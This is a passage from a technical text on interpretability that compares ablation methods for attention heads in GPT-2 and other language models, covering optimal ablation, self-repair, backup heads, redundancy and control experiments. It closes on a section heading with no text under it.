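The result of mean ablation also depends on which texts supply the average. Suppose every prompt in a task ends where a name should come next, and one head only signals that a name is due. The head writes nearly the same vector on every prompt, so replacing its output with the average over those prompts preserves the signal and makes the head appear useless. The same head appears important if the average comes from ordinary text, because that average removes most of the signal. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses averages over natural text to measure token loss, whereas Li and Janson use 20,000 samples from the task they are studying.

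They also average separately at each token position. When prompts differ in length, only the longest prompt reaches the final position, so the average there would be that prompt's own output, and mean ablation would remove nothing. To prevent this, they pool all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

Counterfactual ablation can avoid much of the conflict by changing very little. For the induction head, π could turn "red fox ran home . red" into "blue fox ran home . red", so that the current token has no earlier copy and everything else stays the same. However, somebody has to design π for each task, and some behaviours have no obvious neutral counterpart. The replacement also depends on the original text. In this example, it can contain information about "ran" and "home", and if the model uses that information, the ablation will understate the head's importance.

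### Why the best constant gives the smallest gap

Li and Janson argue that a measure of importance should be based on the best the model could do without the head's information. If neither of two replacements contains information about the text, but one causes more damage, the extra damage can't come from the missing information. They call the increase in average loss the ablation loss gap, and prove that no replacement independent of the text can have a smaller gap than a*.

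Let A be any such replacement, fixed or random, and let g(a) be the average loss when the constant a replaces the head's output.

1. Suppose A takes the value a. Since A is independent of the text, knowing its value says nothing about which text the model received. The expected loss is therefore g(a).
2. The overall loss is the average of g(a) over all the values that A can take.
3. By definition, g(a*) is no larger than g(a) for any a. An average of numbers that are all at least g(a*) can't be below g(a*).

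This covers zero, mean and resample ablation. It doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because h(π(x)) depends on x and step 1 fails.

There is no formula for the constant a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They optimise the 64 numbers that a head in GPT-2 small produces before the output projection. Optimising the 768 numbers after the projection could give a constant with components in directions the head cannot write to. Mean ablation and zero ablation give the same result whether they are applied before or after the projection.

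### Results in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification, a task with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names with different, randomly chosen names. They ablated all 144 heads and 12 MLPs one at a time.

| Ablation | Average gap (KL) | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
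|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the zero-ablation gap was nine times the optimal gap. Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing, since the optimal constant carries no more information about the text than zero does. Even the optimal gap may include some spoofing, because later components might respond to every possible constant as if it carried information.

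The ranking matters more to anyone who uses ablation to find important heads. The rank correlation between zero and counterfactual ablation was 0.590, so the two methods often ranked components differently. Optimal ablation, which does not need matched prompts, came closest to the counterfactual ranking. This is good evidence for optimal ablation only if the counterfactual ranking is roughly right, and nobody has an independent ranking to check it against.

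The two methods also differ more on average than at the median. The average counterfactual gap is over eight times the average optimal gap, so the counterfactual gap must be far larger for some components. This is likely because random names spoof the model, making a head that normally identifies "John" point to a name that isn't in the prompt.

The differences persist when many connections between components are ablated at once. In a second experiment on the same task, Li and Janson kept 1,000 of the 32,491 connections and ablated the rest, choosing the best 1,000 for each method. With optimal constants, the remaining connections had a gap 32% smaller than with counterfactual ablation, 62% smaller than with mean ablation and 88% smaller than with resampling. The choice of replacement therefore heavily affects how much of a behaviour a small part of GPT-2 seems to explain.

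### Is the off-distribution objection a good test?

Replacing an output with zero can give later components unfamiliar inputs, but Li and Janson point out that such inputs are nearly impossible to avoid when changing anything inside a network. The components all respond to the same text, so their outputs are closely related, and changing one creates a combination that would almost never occur. A resampled output is normal by itself, but not alongside the residual stream from a different text. Some unfamiliar combinations do no harm because later components respond to them as they would to the original. Even a familiar input can mislead the model by making it answer for the wrong text.

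*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) draws a similar distinction. Common interventions move a model's internal state outside its normal range, which is harmless for some claims but can also activate "hidden pathways" that the model doesn't normally use. The paper offers no general way to distinguish the two cases. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), this is hard partly because nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

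The problem affects optimal ablation too. Gradient descent can choose a constant that the head never writes, and that constant might keep the loss low by triggering such a pathway. The gap would then understate how much the model normally depends on the head. Although the proof guarantees the smallest gap, the ablated model may not work the way the original did.

### How much the choice matters elsewhere

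The choice of replacement made little difference in one small attention-only model, which had two layers, eight heads per layer and about 3 million parameters. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) mainly studied a measure of how complex each head's weights are, but they checked it against zero, mean and resample ablation at many points in training. For resample ablation, they replaced a head's output on each text with its output on another text from the same batch of 25.

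The curves had much the same shape under all three methods. The one clear exception was a second-layer head that ended up specialising in matched pairs such as brackets. Its zero-ablation effect peaked early in training, around the time previous-token heads began to form, but the other two methods showed no such peak. This would happen if the model briefly depended on the constant part of the head's output, though Wang and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

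Resampling separated the types of head most clearly, which they took as evidence in its favour. This evidence is weak, because resampling would also separate the types if it spoofed the model more for some than for others. They considered the practical differences small enough to use mean ablation by default.

There is reason to expect different replacements to give similar results for induction heads like those Elhage and colleagues studied, which output almost nothing when there was nothing to copy. Later components in such a model would often have received a near-zero output from the head during training, so zeroing the head should give them an input similar to what they received then. Results are more likely to conflict for heads with a large constant output.

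The choice of replacement mattered much more in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024), which removed many heads from GPT-2 small. The task was to predict the third letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". The method worked back from the last layer, permanently removing each head whose ablation changed the predictions by less than a set threshold. Zero ablation could shrink the model by at most about 20%, not counting the embeddings, before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation shrank it by 33%, leaving all the MLPs but only 2 of the 144 heads, and the model still got every validation prompt right.

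García-Carrasco and colleagues explain that zeros are more likely than averages to push later components off-distribution. Because the prompts had a fixed form, the averages could preserve whatever the heads contribute on every prompt, such as the expectation of a capital letter. The result shows that 142 heads did not need to respond to the particular words, but it does not show that the model could do the task without any of those heads' output.

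No replacement is consistently best in larger models. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced a random half of the individual numbers that heads produce before the output projection. Next-token accuracy in Mistral 7B fell from 60% to 48% when they replaced each number with zero, 50% with its mean, and 51% with its most common value, which they call peak ablation. The three results are close because most of the numbers were centred on zero.

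Resampling reduced accuracy to between 18% and 27%, but the resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. The first two are much stranger than the ordinary text that resample ablation usually draws on. Yet in RoBERTa, another language model, resampling from random tokens caused the smallest rise in loss when 90% of the numbers were replaced.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that zero and mean ablation gave similar results. It tested the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6% when zeros replaced the heads' outputs and by 36.3% when means did. On arithmetic, it fell by 60.2% and 55.4%. These differences between the methods are smaller than the variation between samples of the test data. Removing five random heads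 lowered GSM8K performance by about 6%. For the selected heads, most of the damage seems to come from losing the variation in their outputs. The paper otherwise uses zero ablation, so it doesn't show whether selecting heads by mean ablation would have given the same five.

In their study of few-shot learning, Yin and Steinhardt also tried what they call random ablation, which replaces a head's output with that of a different, randomly chosen head. This differs from resample ablation, which uses the same head's output on another text. A vector from another head may point in directions that the ablated head never uses, so it could be a more unusual input for later components.

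### The case for keeping zero

Zero ablation needs no reference texts, matched prompts or optimisation, so two researchers who zero the same head make exactly the same change. It is also the right test for some purposes, such as deciding whether to delete a head to save computation, because the model will then have to run with nothing in the head's place. Kadem and Zheng call zero ablation a clear test of necessity, and describe mean ablation as only a partial answer to the off-distribution problem. In October 2026, Huang still used zero ablation for GPT-2 small, relying on comparisons with other heads to interpret the effects.

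Park and colleagues replaced head outputs with zero after mean ablation failed to distinguish between two groups of heads. They compared "reasoning heads", active only after a model received extra training in mathematical reasoning, with heads active only before that training. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mean ablation of five heads from either group lowered the score on a set of competition problems from about 60 to about 50. They attribute this to the prompts, which differ so much in length, content and stage of reasoning that no average represents them well.

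That is a good reason to distrust the average, but failing to separate the groups isn't evidence that the method is wrong, because the two groups might matter equally. When Park and colleagues used zero ablation in the same model, which group mattered more depended on the problems. On the same kind of competition problems, zeroing reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, while zeroing the other group lowered it to 53.0. On the 2025 problems from a different competition, zeroing reasoning heads lowered the score from 26.6 to 16.6, while zeroing the other group lowered it to 23.3. Park and colleagues therefore treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them, and not as an accurate estimate of what the heads contribute.

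Zero would be a fair replacement if the model had learned in training to treat zero as "no information". Dropout, which sets random parts of a network to zero during training, could teach it this. But Li and Janson point out that retraining with dropout produces a different model, because dropout encourages the model to spread each job over many components. The ablations would be more accurate, but the components would be less specialised.

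Their proof also makes zero ablation useful as a first test in models trained without dropout. The optimal gap is never larger than the zero gap when both use the same loss and the same texts. If zeroing a head barely changes the model's predictions, the best constant must work at least as well, so researchers do not need to search for it. They can therefore zero each head in turn, then use slower methods only on the heads with large effects, where they still have to separate lost information from spoofing.

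## Why can a head matter and yet show little effect when removed?

Screening heads by zeroing them one at a time misses any head whose removal barely changes the model's performance. Michel and colleagues found that only 8 of 96 heads in a translation model made a significant difference when removed individually, but it doesn't follow that the other 88 did nothing.

Removing a head that matters can have little effect for three reasons. In saturation, the head's contribution is lost but the chosen measure barely changes. In redundancy, several heads always do the same job, and the remaining ones are enough. In self-repair, later components change their output in ways that compensate for the loss once the head is removed. The three can occur together, but detecting each one requires a different experiment.

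### Saturation

Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit of B, and all other paths together add 0, 1 and 0 to the logits of B, C and D.

| Removed | Logits for B, C, D | B's lead over C | Probability of B | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6, 1, 0 | 5 | 99.1% | 0.01 |
| One head | 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 84.4% | 0.17 |
| Both heads | 0, 1, 0 | −1 | 21.2% | 1.55 |

Removing one head raises the loss by 0.16 nats and removing both raises it by 1.54, almost ten times as much. The intact model gives B such a high probability that the loss changes little until B's lead is nearly gone. Neither head compensates for the other's removal, since each writes exactly the same vector whether or not the other is present.

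Measuring the lead as the difference between two logits avoids the problem, because the lead falls by 3 with each removal. Accuracy makes the problem worse because it only checks whether B comes first, so it would show no effect from removing one head.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) gives an example from larger models, which had to choose between what a picture showed and what they had learned in training. Removing a group of 21 heads from Qwen-VL 7B often flipped the answer. In 85.5% of the cases that flipped, removing one head alone was never enough to flip it. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. The appendix attributes the difference to redundancy, but it also reports that removing single heads lowered the answer's logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so many individual effects were missed by counting only flipped answers.

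### Redundancy

Logit differences don't fully solve the problem, because a similar flattening can happen inside the model. In a variation on the earlier example, "red fox ran home . red", the first layer has two previous-token heads instead of one. Each adds 5 to the induction head's score for "fox", and the other five scores are 0. As before, the induction head adds 6 to the logit of "fox" if it puts all its weight there.

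| Previous-token heads removed | Score for "fox" | Weight on "fox" | Added to logit of "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 99.98% | 6.0 |
| One | 5 | 97% | 5.8 |
| Both | 0 | 17% | 1.0 |

Removing one of the two previous-token heads lowers the logit by 0.2, and removing both lowers it by 5.0. Removing one has little effect even on the logit because either head is enough to direct the induction head's attention. The remaining head was already doing the same job in the intact model, as a recording of its output there would show, and it doesn't change in response to the removal.

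A real case is the 51-million-parameter model in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, whose four first-layer heads did more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. It has eight layers of 16 heads. Its training data were simple stories, some of them interrupted by a memory test. The text states a secret code, continues with other material and then asks for the code, which is one of 512 words. The four heads attend from the question back to the code much more than the other heads in their layer do. At training step 4,000, zeroing heads had these effects on the test:

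| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 |
| All four of these | 0.151 |
| Four control heads | 0.847 |
| All 16 heads | 0.129 |

Someone who tested only heads 3 and 6 would probably have dismissed both. Removing all four heads lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the entire layer, so the other 12 heads contribute very little to this task. They do matter for ordinary text, where removing the whole layer raised the loss from 1.71 to 3.96 nats, whereas removing the four raised it only to 1.82.

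The table shows that the model depends on the four heads as a group far more than on any one of them. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* calls this redundancy and concludes that no single head among the four is sufficient, but the table doesn't quite show that. Testing whether head 15 is sufficient would require removing the other three and keeping it.

It also doesn't establish which of the three causes is at work. Accuracy depends only on the top-ranked word, so four heads that each added to the correct word's logit could produce the same pattern through saturation. The four heads can't repair one another, because they are in the same layer and don't receive one another's output, but components in the seven later layers could change in response to a removal. Recording the logits in each run would show how much of the pattern comes from measuring accuracy rather than logits.

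### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers discovered self-repair while studying indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence that mentions two names with the one that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small does this in terms of 26 heads. Some detect which name occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and three "name-mover" heads near the end of the model attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

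Wang and colleagues had good evidence that the three name-mover heads copy the right name to the output. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on that name. When names were passed through the heads' OV circuits, the same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Yet removing all three did less damage than this evidence would suggest, because other heads that normally do not copy the name to the output began to do so. Wang and colleagues called these backup name-mover heads.

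Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this handover in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name-movers reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name-movers and the backups together caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

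To test whether the backups' increased contribution protects the prediction, Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers again while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The lead fell by 0.57 more than it had when the backups were free to respond. This is good evidence that the backups' response helps protect the prediction, but 0.57 is only about half of the 1.11 by which their direct contribution had grown. Other components, or a change in normalization, presumably account for the difference. The known list of backups also seems incomplete, because freezing a different set of eight heads, chosen by a method described below, lowered the lead by 0.90.

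### Comparing direct and total effects

The general test for self-repair compares two measurements of the same head. The direct effect is how much the head's output, multiplied by W_U, directly adds to the correct token's logit, with the final normalization held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when we ablate the head and recompute everything after it. If nothing downstream responds to the ablation, the two effects are equal in size and opposite in sign.

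Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablation reduces its direct effect to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Researchers can look for the source of the 0.3 by comparing the direct effect of every later component before and after the ablation.

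In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the total and direct effects of ablation in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They removed whole layers of attention heads by replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation should also disrupt later components, but in most layers it was smaller.

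In the illustrations in "The Hydra Effect", removing one attention layer made one later attention layer contribute more to the right answer, while most others hardly changed. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLPs, which had been lowering the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

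Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 learned to keep backup heads because it was trained with dropout. The experiment in *The Hydra Effect* ruled out dropout as a necessary cause, since its model was trained without dropout and still compensated for the ablation.

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. In models of several families and sizes, the rest of the network still partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers. The amount of this repair varied enormously, even for the same head. It could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's whole direct effect on another, in which case the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. For some heads, direct effect and total effect had no clear relationship.

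This comparison works only for heads that write directly to the logits, such as name-movers. The previous-token head in the "red fox" example helps only by changing where a later head attends, so its direct effect is near zero and the formula is uninformative. In such cases, one can use the freezing experiment instead, ablating the head while holding a suspected backup at its original output, and check whether the model does worse than it did when the backup's output was free to change.

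### The share due to layer normalization

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of models where no other head or MLP could respond. Only the final layer normalization was left. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream vector, so the normalization's divisor falls from S to a smaller value S′, and everything that remains becomes larger. For a head with nothing but the normalization after it,

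change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale makes it look as if more than half of the lost contribution had been restored.

Much of that repair is an artefact of looking at a single logit. If the runner-up has a logit of 12, rescaling raises that too. Ablation cuts the right token's lead from 3 to 2.5, and rescaling brings it back only to 2.5 × 1.02 = 2.55, restoring 0.05 of the lost 0.5.

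Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization repairs about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and counting only the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest. They had to limit the percentage for each token to between 0 and 100, and they regard the figure as a rough indication. Elsewhere they describe it as up to 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if later components repair half of a head's direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is 60% of the repair.

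The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, S fell on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Some of what looks like self-repair after zero ablation may therefore be caused by setting the output to zero.

Normalization does not explain the backup name-movers. Gong and colleagues repeated their ablations with the normalization divisors fixed at their original values, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance. On average, the other heads no longer grew in importance.

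### Is a repaired head important?

A model can also appear to repair itself because later neurons erase less once a head is removed. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct token's logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This gives a self-repair of 0.7, even though no backup has taken over the head's work.

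When a head is removed, final MLP layers can make up for part of its lost effect. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this repair to small sets of neurons, which varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

In the erasure example, the total effect of 0.3 measures how much the logit would fall without the head, while the direct effect of 1 measures what the head writes. Similarly, the name-movers' small total effect correctly predicts that the model can still do the task without them, but it would be wrong to infer that they do no copying in the intact model.

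Nobody knows why models have backups for failures that never happen in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components, which would reward robustness. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same task, and the earliest one to do it leaves a signal that the task is finished. Removing that head removes the signal, so a later head does the task instead. The backup name-movers fit this account because they copy names in some other texts. They also start copying when researchers give them the residual stream that the regular name-movers receive.

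The account fits some heads less well. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. If that is right, small effects from removing induction heads need another explanation.

### Heads in parallel and heads in a chain

Removing heads together can reveal how they work together. For two heads, define

interaction = joint effect − (effect of removing head 1 + effect of removing head 2)

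Two previous-token heads that do the same job are in parallel. In the example above, removing either head lowers the logit of "fox" by 0.2, and removing both lowers it by 5.0. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, or 5.0 − 0.4 = 4.6. The joint effect is larger than the sum because either head can still do most of the job when only the other is removed.

A previous-token head and an induction head form a chain. In the original "red fox" circuit, which has one of each, the induction head adds 5.8 to the logit of "fox". Without the previous-token head it adds only 1.0, so removing the previous-token head lowers the logit by 4.8. Removing the induction head lowers it by 5.8, and so does removing both. The interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, is 5.8 − 10.6 = −4.8. It is negative because the previous-token head acts through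 the induction head, so removing it has no further effect once the induction head is gone.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. In the saturation example, the interaction is 1.22 nats when measured by loss but zero when measured by B's lead over C. An interaction in the loss alone is therefore weak evidence of backup or redundancy.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found both patterns in GPT-2 small. The test gave the model 128 random tokens and then repeated them. The copying gain is the average loss on the first block minus that on the second, and the intact model's gain was 12.40 nats. Wang used the weights alone to group heads that seemed able to pass information to one another, and one group of 30 contained the five heads with the strongest induction patterns. Replacing heads' outputs with their averages destroyed these shares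 of the gain:

| Heads removed | Share of copying gain destroyed |
|---|---|
| Main previous-token head | 1.9% |
| 24 other heads in the group | 13.5% |
| Those 25 heads together | 72.9% |
| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| All 30 heads | 94.7% |

The previous-token head and the 24 others behave like heads in parallel. Their separate effects sum to 15.4%, far below their joint effect of 72.9%. The most natural explanation is that some of the 24 can also give the induction heads information about what came before each token. But when Wang removed the five induction heads and the other 25 separately, the effects summed to 133.7%, well above the 94.7% for removing all 30 together. We would expect this if the 25 supply information that the five need.

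The same 30 heads can therefore show either pattern, depending on how one divides them. The second result is also less informative than it looks. A model can hardly lose much more than its entire copying gain, so if removing either of two sets destroys over half of that gain, their separate effects will almost certainly add up to more than their joint effect. The result shows that neither set can produce most of the gain without the other, but the two sets could be working side by side instead of in sequence.

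The effect of the five strongest induction heads varied widely between models:

| Model | Gain destroyed by removing five induction heads |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 63.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% |

Wang treats GPT-Neo as a caveat because removing 32 random heads from that model also eliminated 63.5% of the gain. The highest figure among the other models is 60.8%. The figures for the larger GPT-2 models are low partly because five heads are a much smaller share of the 384 in GPT-2 medium than of the 144 in GPT-2 small. But removing five heads from Pythia-2.8B, which has 1,024, still had a large effect.

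By a rough calculation, saturation hides some of the five heads' contribution in GPT-2 medium, but not most of it. Removing the five heads raised the loss on the repeated block from 0.20 to 0.62 nats, so the typical probability of the right token fell from about 82% to 54%. This lowers the token's log-odds by about 1.4, while removing the model's whole group of 47 heads lowers them by about 13. Measured in log-odds, the five heads therefore account for about a tenth of the effect instead of 4.7%.

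The remaining explanations are redundancy and self-repair. Wang describes the heads left after ablation as redundant machinery, but the experiment only compares sets of ablations, so it doesn't show whether those heads were already copying or started only when the five ablated heads were gone. A high attention-pattern score can identify heads that do induction, but it can't show how many other heads would be enough without them.

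### Overdetermination

Philosophers of causation call this problem overdetermination. If two stones hit a window at once and either alone would have broken it, the window would still have broken without one of them. By the simplest counterfactual test, then, neither stone caused the damage. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that most interventions on neural networks rely on this kind of test, which goes back to Hume and Lewis, and so they systematically miss causes when more than one is sufficient on its own.

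Redundant heads are like two stones that hit a window together, each hard enough to break it. A backup head is more like a second thrower who throws only if the first one misses, which philosophers call preemption. McGrath and colleagues suggest borrowing from Joseph Halpern's work on actual causation, which looks for dependence while holding chosen facts fixed. Freezing the backup name-mover heads applies this method. It keeps them from compensating when the main heads are removed, just as stopping the second thrower makes the window's breaking depend on the first throw.

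Mueller adds that dependence is often not transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. The hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, the output may depend on a later head, and that head on an earlier one, even though removing the earlier head leaves the output unchanged.

### Removing groups

Group ablation deals with all three causes if the right heads are chosen. Removing every head that contributes to a saturated prediction changes the loss. Removing all the redundant heads leaves none to perform their shared function, and removing the backup heads with the primary ones prevents them from taking over. Kadem and Zheng observe that common tests of an explanation assume that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. Group ablation doesn't need that assumption.

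*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the assumption also affects experiments on single components. The measured effect of replacing one component's output includes its interactions with the states of other components. Therefore, components in GPT-2's indirect object circuit that matter only under certain conditions either look unimportant or get inflated scores.

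It is hard to find the right group of heads to ablate together because there are so many possibilities. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. At one ablation per second, testing all the pairs would take about three hours, and all the groups of three nearly six days. The name-movers and their known backups total 11 heads. There are about 9 × 10¹⁵ groups of that size, and testing them all would take some 300 million years. Groups of all sizes number 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

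Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting from heads that a researcher already knows about:

1. Ablate each remaining head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the known heads, ablate each remaining head again, and measure the further change.
3. Rank the heads by how much their effect grew between the two steps.

With 141 remaining heads, this takes fewer than 300 evaluations. It includes interactions of every order between a candidate and the known heads, because step 2 removes all the known heads at once. For the name-movers, the ranking separated the eight documented backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ranking by ordinary single-head ablation. If a backup is completely inactive in the intact model, ablation can distinguish it from a useless head only when the primary heads are also removed.

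The method depends on starting with the right set of heads. When Gong and colleagues started with 16 other sets of three heads, chosen so that removing them did similar damage at similar depths, the AUROC fell to 0.40, no better than chance. The method also did less well where nobody had documented the backups beforehand. In 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of head, its scores agreed with the amount of repair each head provided, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. A single pass can also miss a backup that becomes active only after the first backups are removed.

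Removing more heads at once to catch such cases also does general damage to the model. In GPT-2 large, Wang removed 184 of the 720 heads and destroyed 108.5% of the copying gain, so the model predicted the repeated block worse than the first one. But the loss on ordinary text rose by 4.8 nats, and removing 184 random heads destroyed more than 20% of the gain. The effect of removing a large group therefore needs a matched control before one can credit it to the heads in that group.

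## When is a drop in performance evidence about this head and this task?

A drop in score after an ablation may have little to do with the head or the task. The code may have removed something else, the head may have topped the ranking by luck, or removing it may have harmed everything the model does. Huang checked for these problems in GPT-2 small, using a simple copying task.

Each prompt contained four different common words, a full stop and the first three words again, as in "red fox ran home . red fox ran", where the right answer is "home". Huang generated 200 prompts and, before measuring any head, split them into a discovery half for choosing heads and a held-out half for testing them. Huang used another 200 prompts, containing simple sums such as "Q: 7+12=", only to check whether the chosen heads mattered more for copying than for an unrelated task.

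Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and measured how far the average log-probability of the right answer fell. This fall equals the rise in loss, measured in nats. The five heads with the largest effects on the discovery prompts became the candidates. Three are in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last.

### Removing the wrong thing

Huang compared correct ablation with the mistake of zeroing columns after the output projection. Across the 144 heads, the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057 and shared none of their top five heads. They differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head, more than twice the average effect of removing a random head.

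The correlation is stronger evidence than the lack of overlap. Two sets of five heads drawn at random from 144 have no head in common about 84% of the time, so the lack of overlap shows only that the faulty method did no better than chance at finding the right heads. The faulty method's output would not have looked suspicious, because it also ranks all the heads and has a top five.

Lesion research on animals has had a similar problem. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes experiments in which surgeons removed monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex by suction. The monkeys then had difficulty relearning which objects brought a reward, so the region seemed necessary for this. But suction also cuts nerve fibres that pass through the region. When researchers used a toxin that killed the local cells and spared the fibres, the monkeys relearned normally. Removing a small strip of tissue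 to cut the fibres brought the difficulty back.

### Floor and ceiling effects

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the sums, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on the sums. Its accuracy on copying was close to 100%, where a large effect would show but a moderate one might not. If the right word started with a probability of 44% and the next most likely word had 5%, an ablation could cut the right word to 10% without changing the model's answer.

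The log-probability of the right answer could still rise or fall on both tasks. It averaged −7.44 on the sums, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 1,700. Huang therefore used log-probability to choose and test the heads, and also reported accuracy.

### Choosing and testing heads on the same prompts

The largest of 144 noisy measurements will look impressive even if no head affects the task. Suppose every head's true effect is zero, and sampling error gives the measured effects a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The top five would average about 0.11 nats. If the same five heads were measured again on new prompts, their average would be close to zero.

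Huang's candidates passed this test easily. On the held-out prompts, removing one of them lowered the right word's log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.353 to 0.474. This would reduce the word's typical probability from about 44% to 29%. The full ranking of heads was also nearly the same on the two halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

The held-out prompts use the same template and the same pool of words as the discovery prompts. Testing on them reduces the risk that the heads were selected by chance, but it can't show that the heads matter for copying in longer or more natural text. Huang also used only one split, so it is unclear whether another split would have produced the same five heads.

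### What would removing other heads do?

Huang used two kinds of control, each with 1,000 sets of five heads. For the random control, Huang drew each set from all 144 heads. For the layer-matched control, each set had three other heads from the first layer, one from the second and one from the last.

| Heads | Average cost on copying (nats) | Middle 90% of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Five candidates | 0.412 | – |
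| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No control set of either kind reached 0.412. The p-value is (k + 1)/(1,000 + 1), where k is the number of control sets that do at least as much damage as the candidates. Here k is 0, so p is 0.001, the lowest possible value with 1,000 sets.

Layer matching matters because every later layer uses what the first layer writes, so removing almost any first-layer head might do harm. The difference was small in GPT-2 but can be large. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, found that removing five random first-layer heads from OLMo 1B raised the loss by an average of 0.60 nats, about a third of the 1.85-nat increase from removing the five heads under study.

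Controls can also mislead if they include candidate heads. In Pythia-2.8B, Wang removed a group of 443 heads that made up more than half the heads in many layers, so an exactly layer-matched control had to reuse 222 of them. Removing the heads in that control eliminated 90.5% of the model's copying gain, while removing the same number of heads from outside the group eliminated 2.9%. Huang's layer-matched sets exclude all the candidates.

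The spread of the controls matters as much as their average. When Wang removed the 24 less prominent heads of the copying group in GPT-2 small, 13.5% of the gain disappeared. Removing each of five matched control sets eliminated a median of 5.6% of the gain, but one of them eliminated 36.1%. With only five control sets, the p-value can't be lower than 1/6.

Huang's controls needed no extra runs, because the figure for each control set is the average of five single-head effects already measured. The comparison is fair only because the 0.412 nats is also an average of single-head effects. If a researcher removes five candidates together, each control set must also be removed together, since the effects of separate removals don't simply add up.

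### Is the effect specific to copying?

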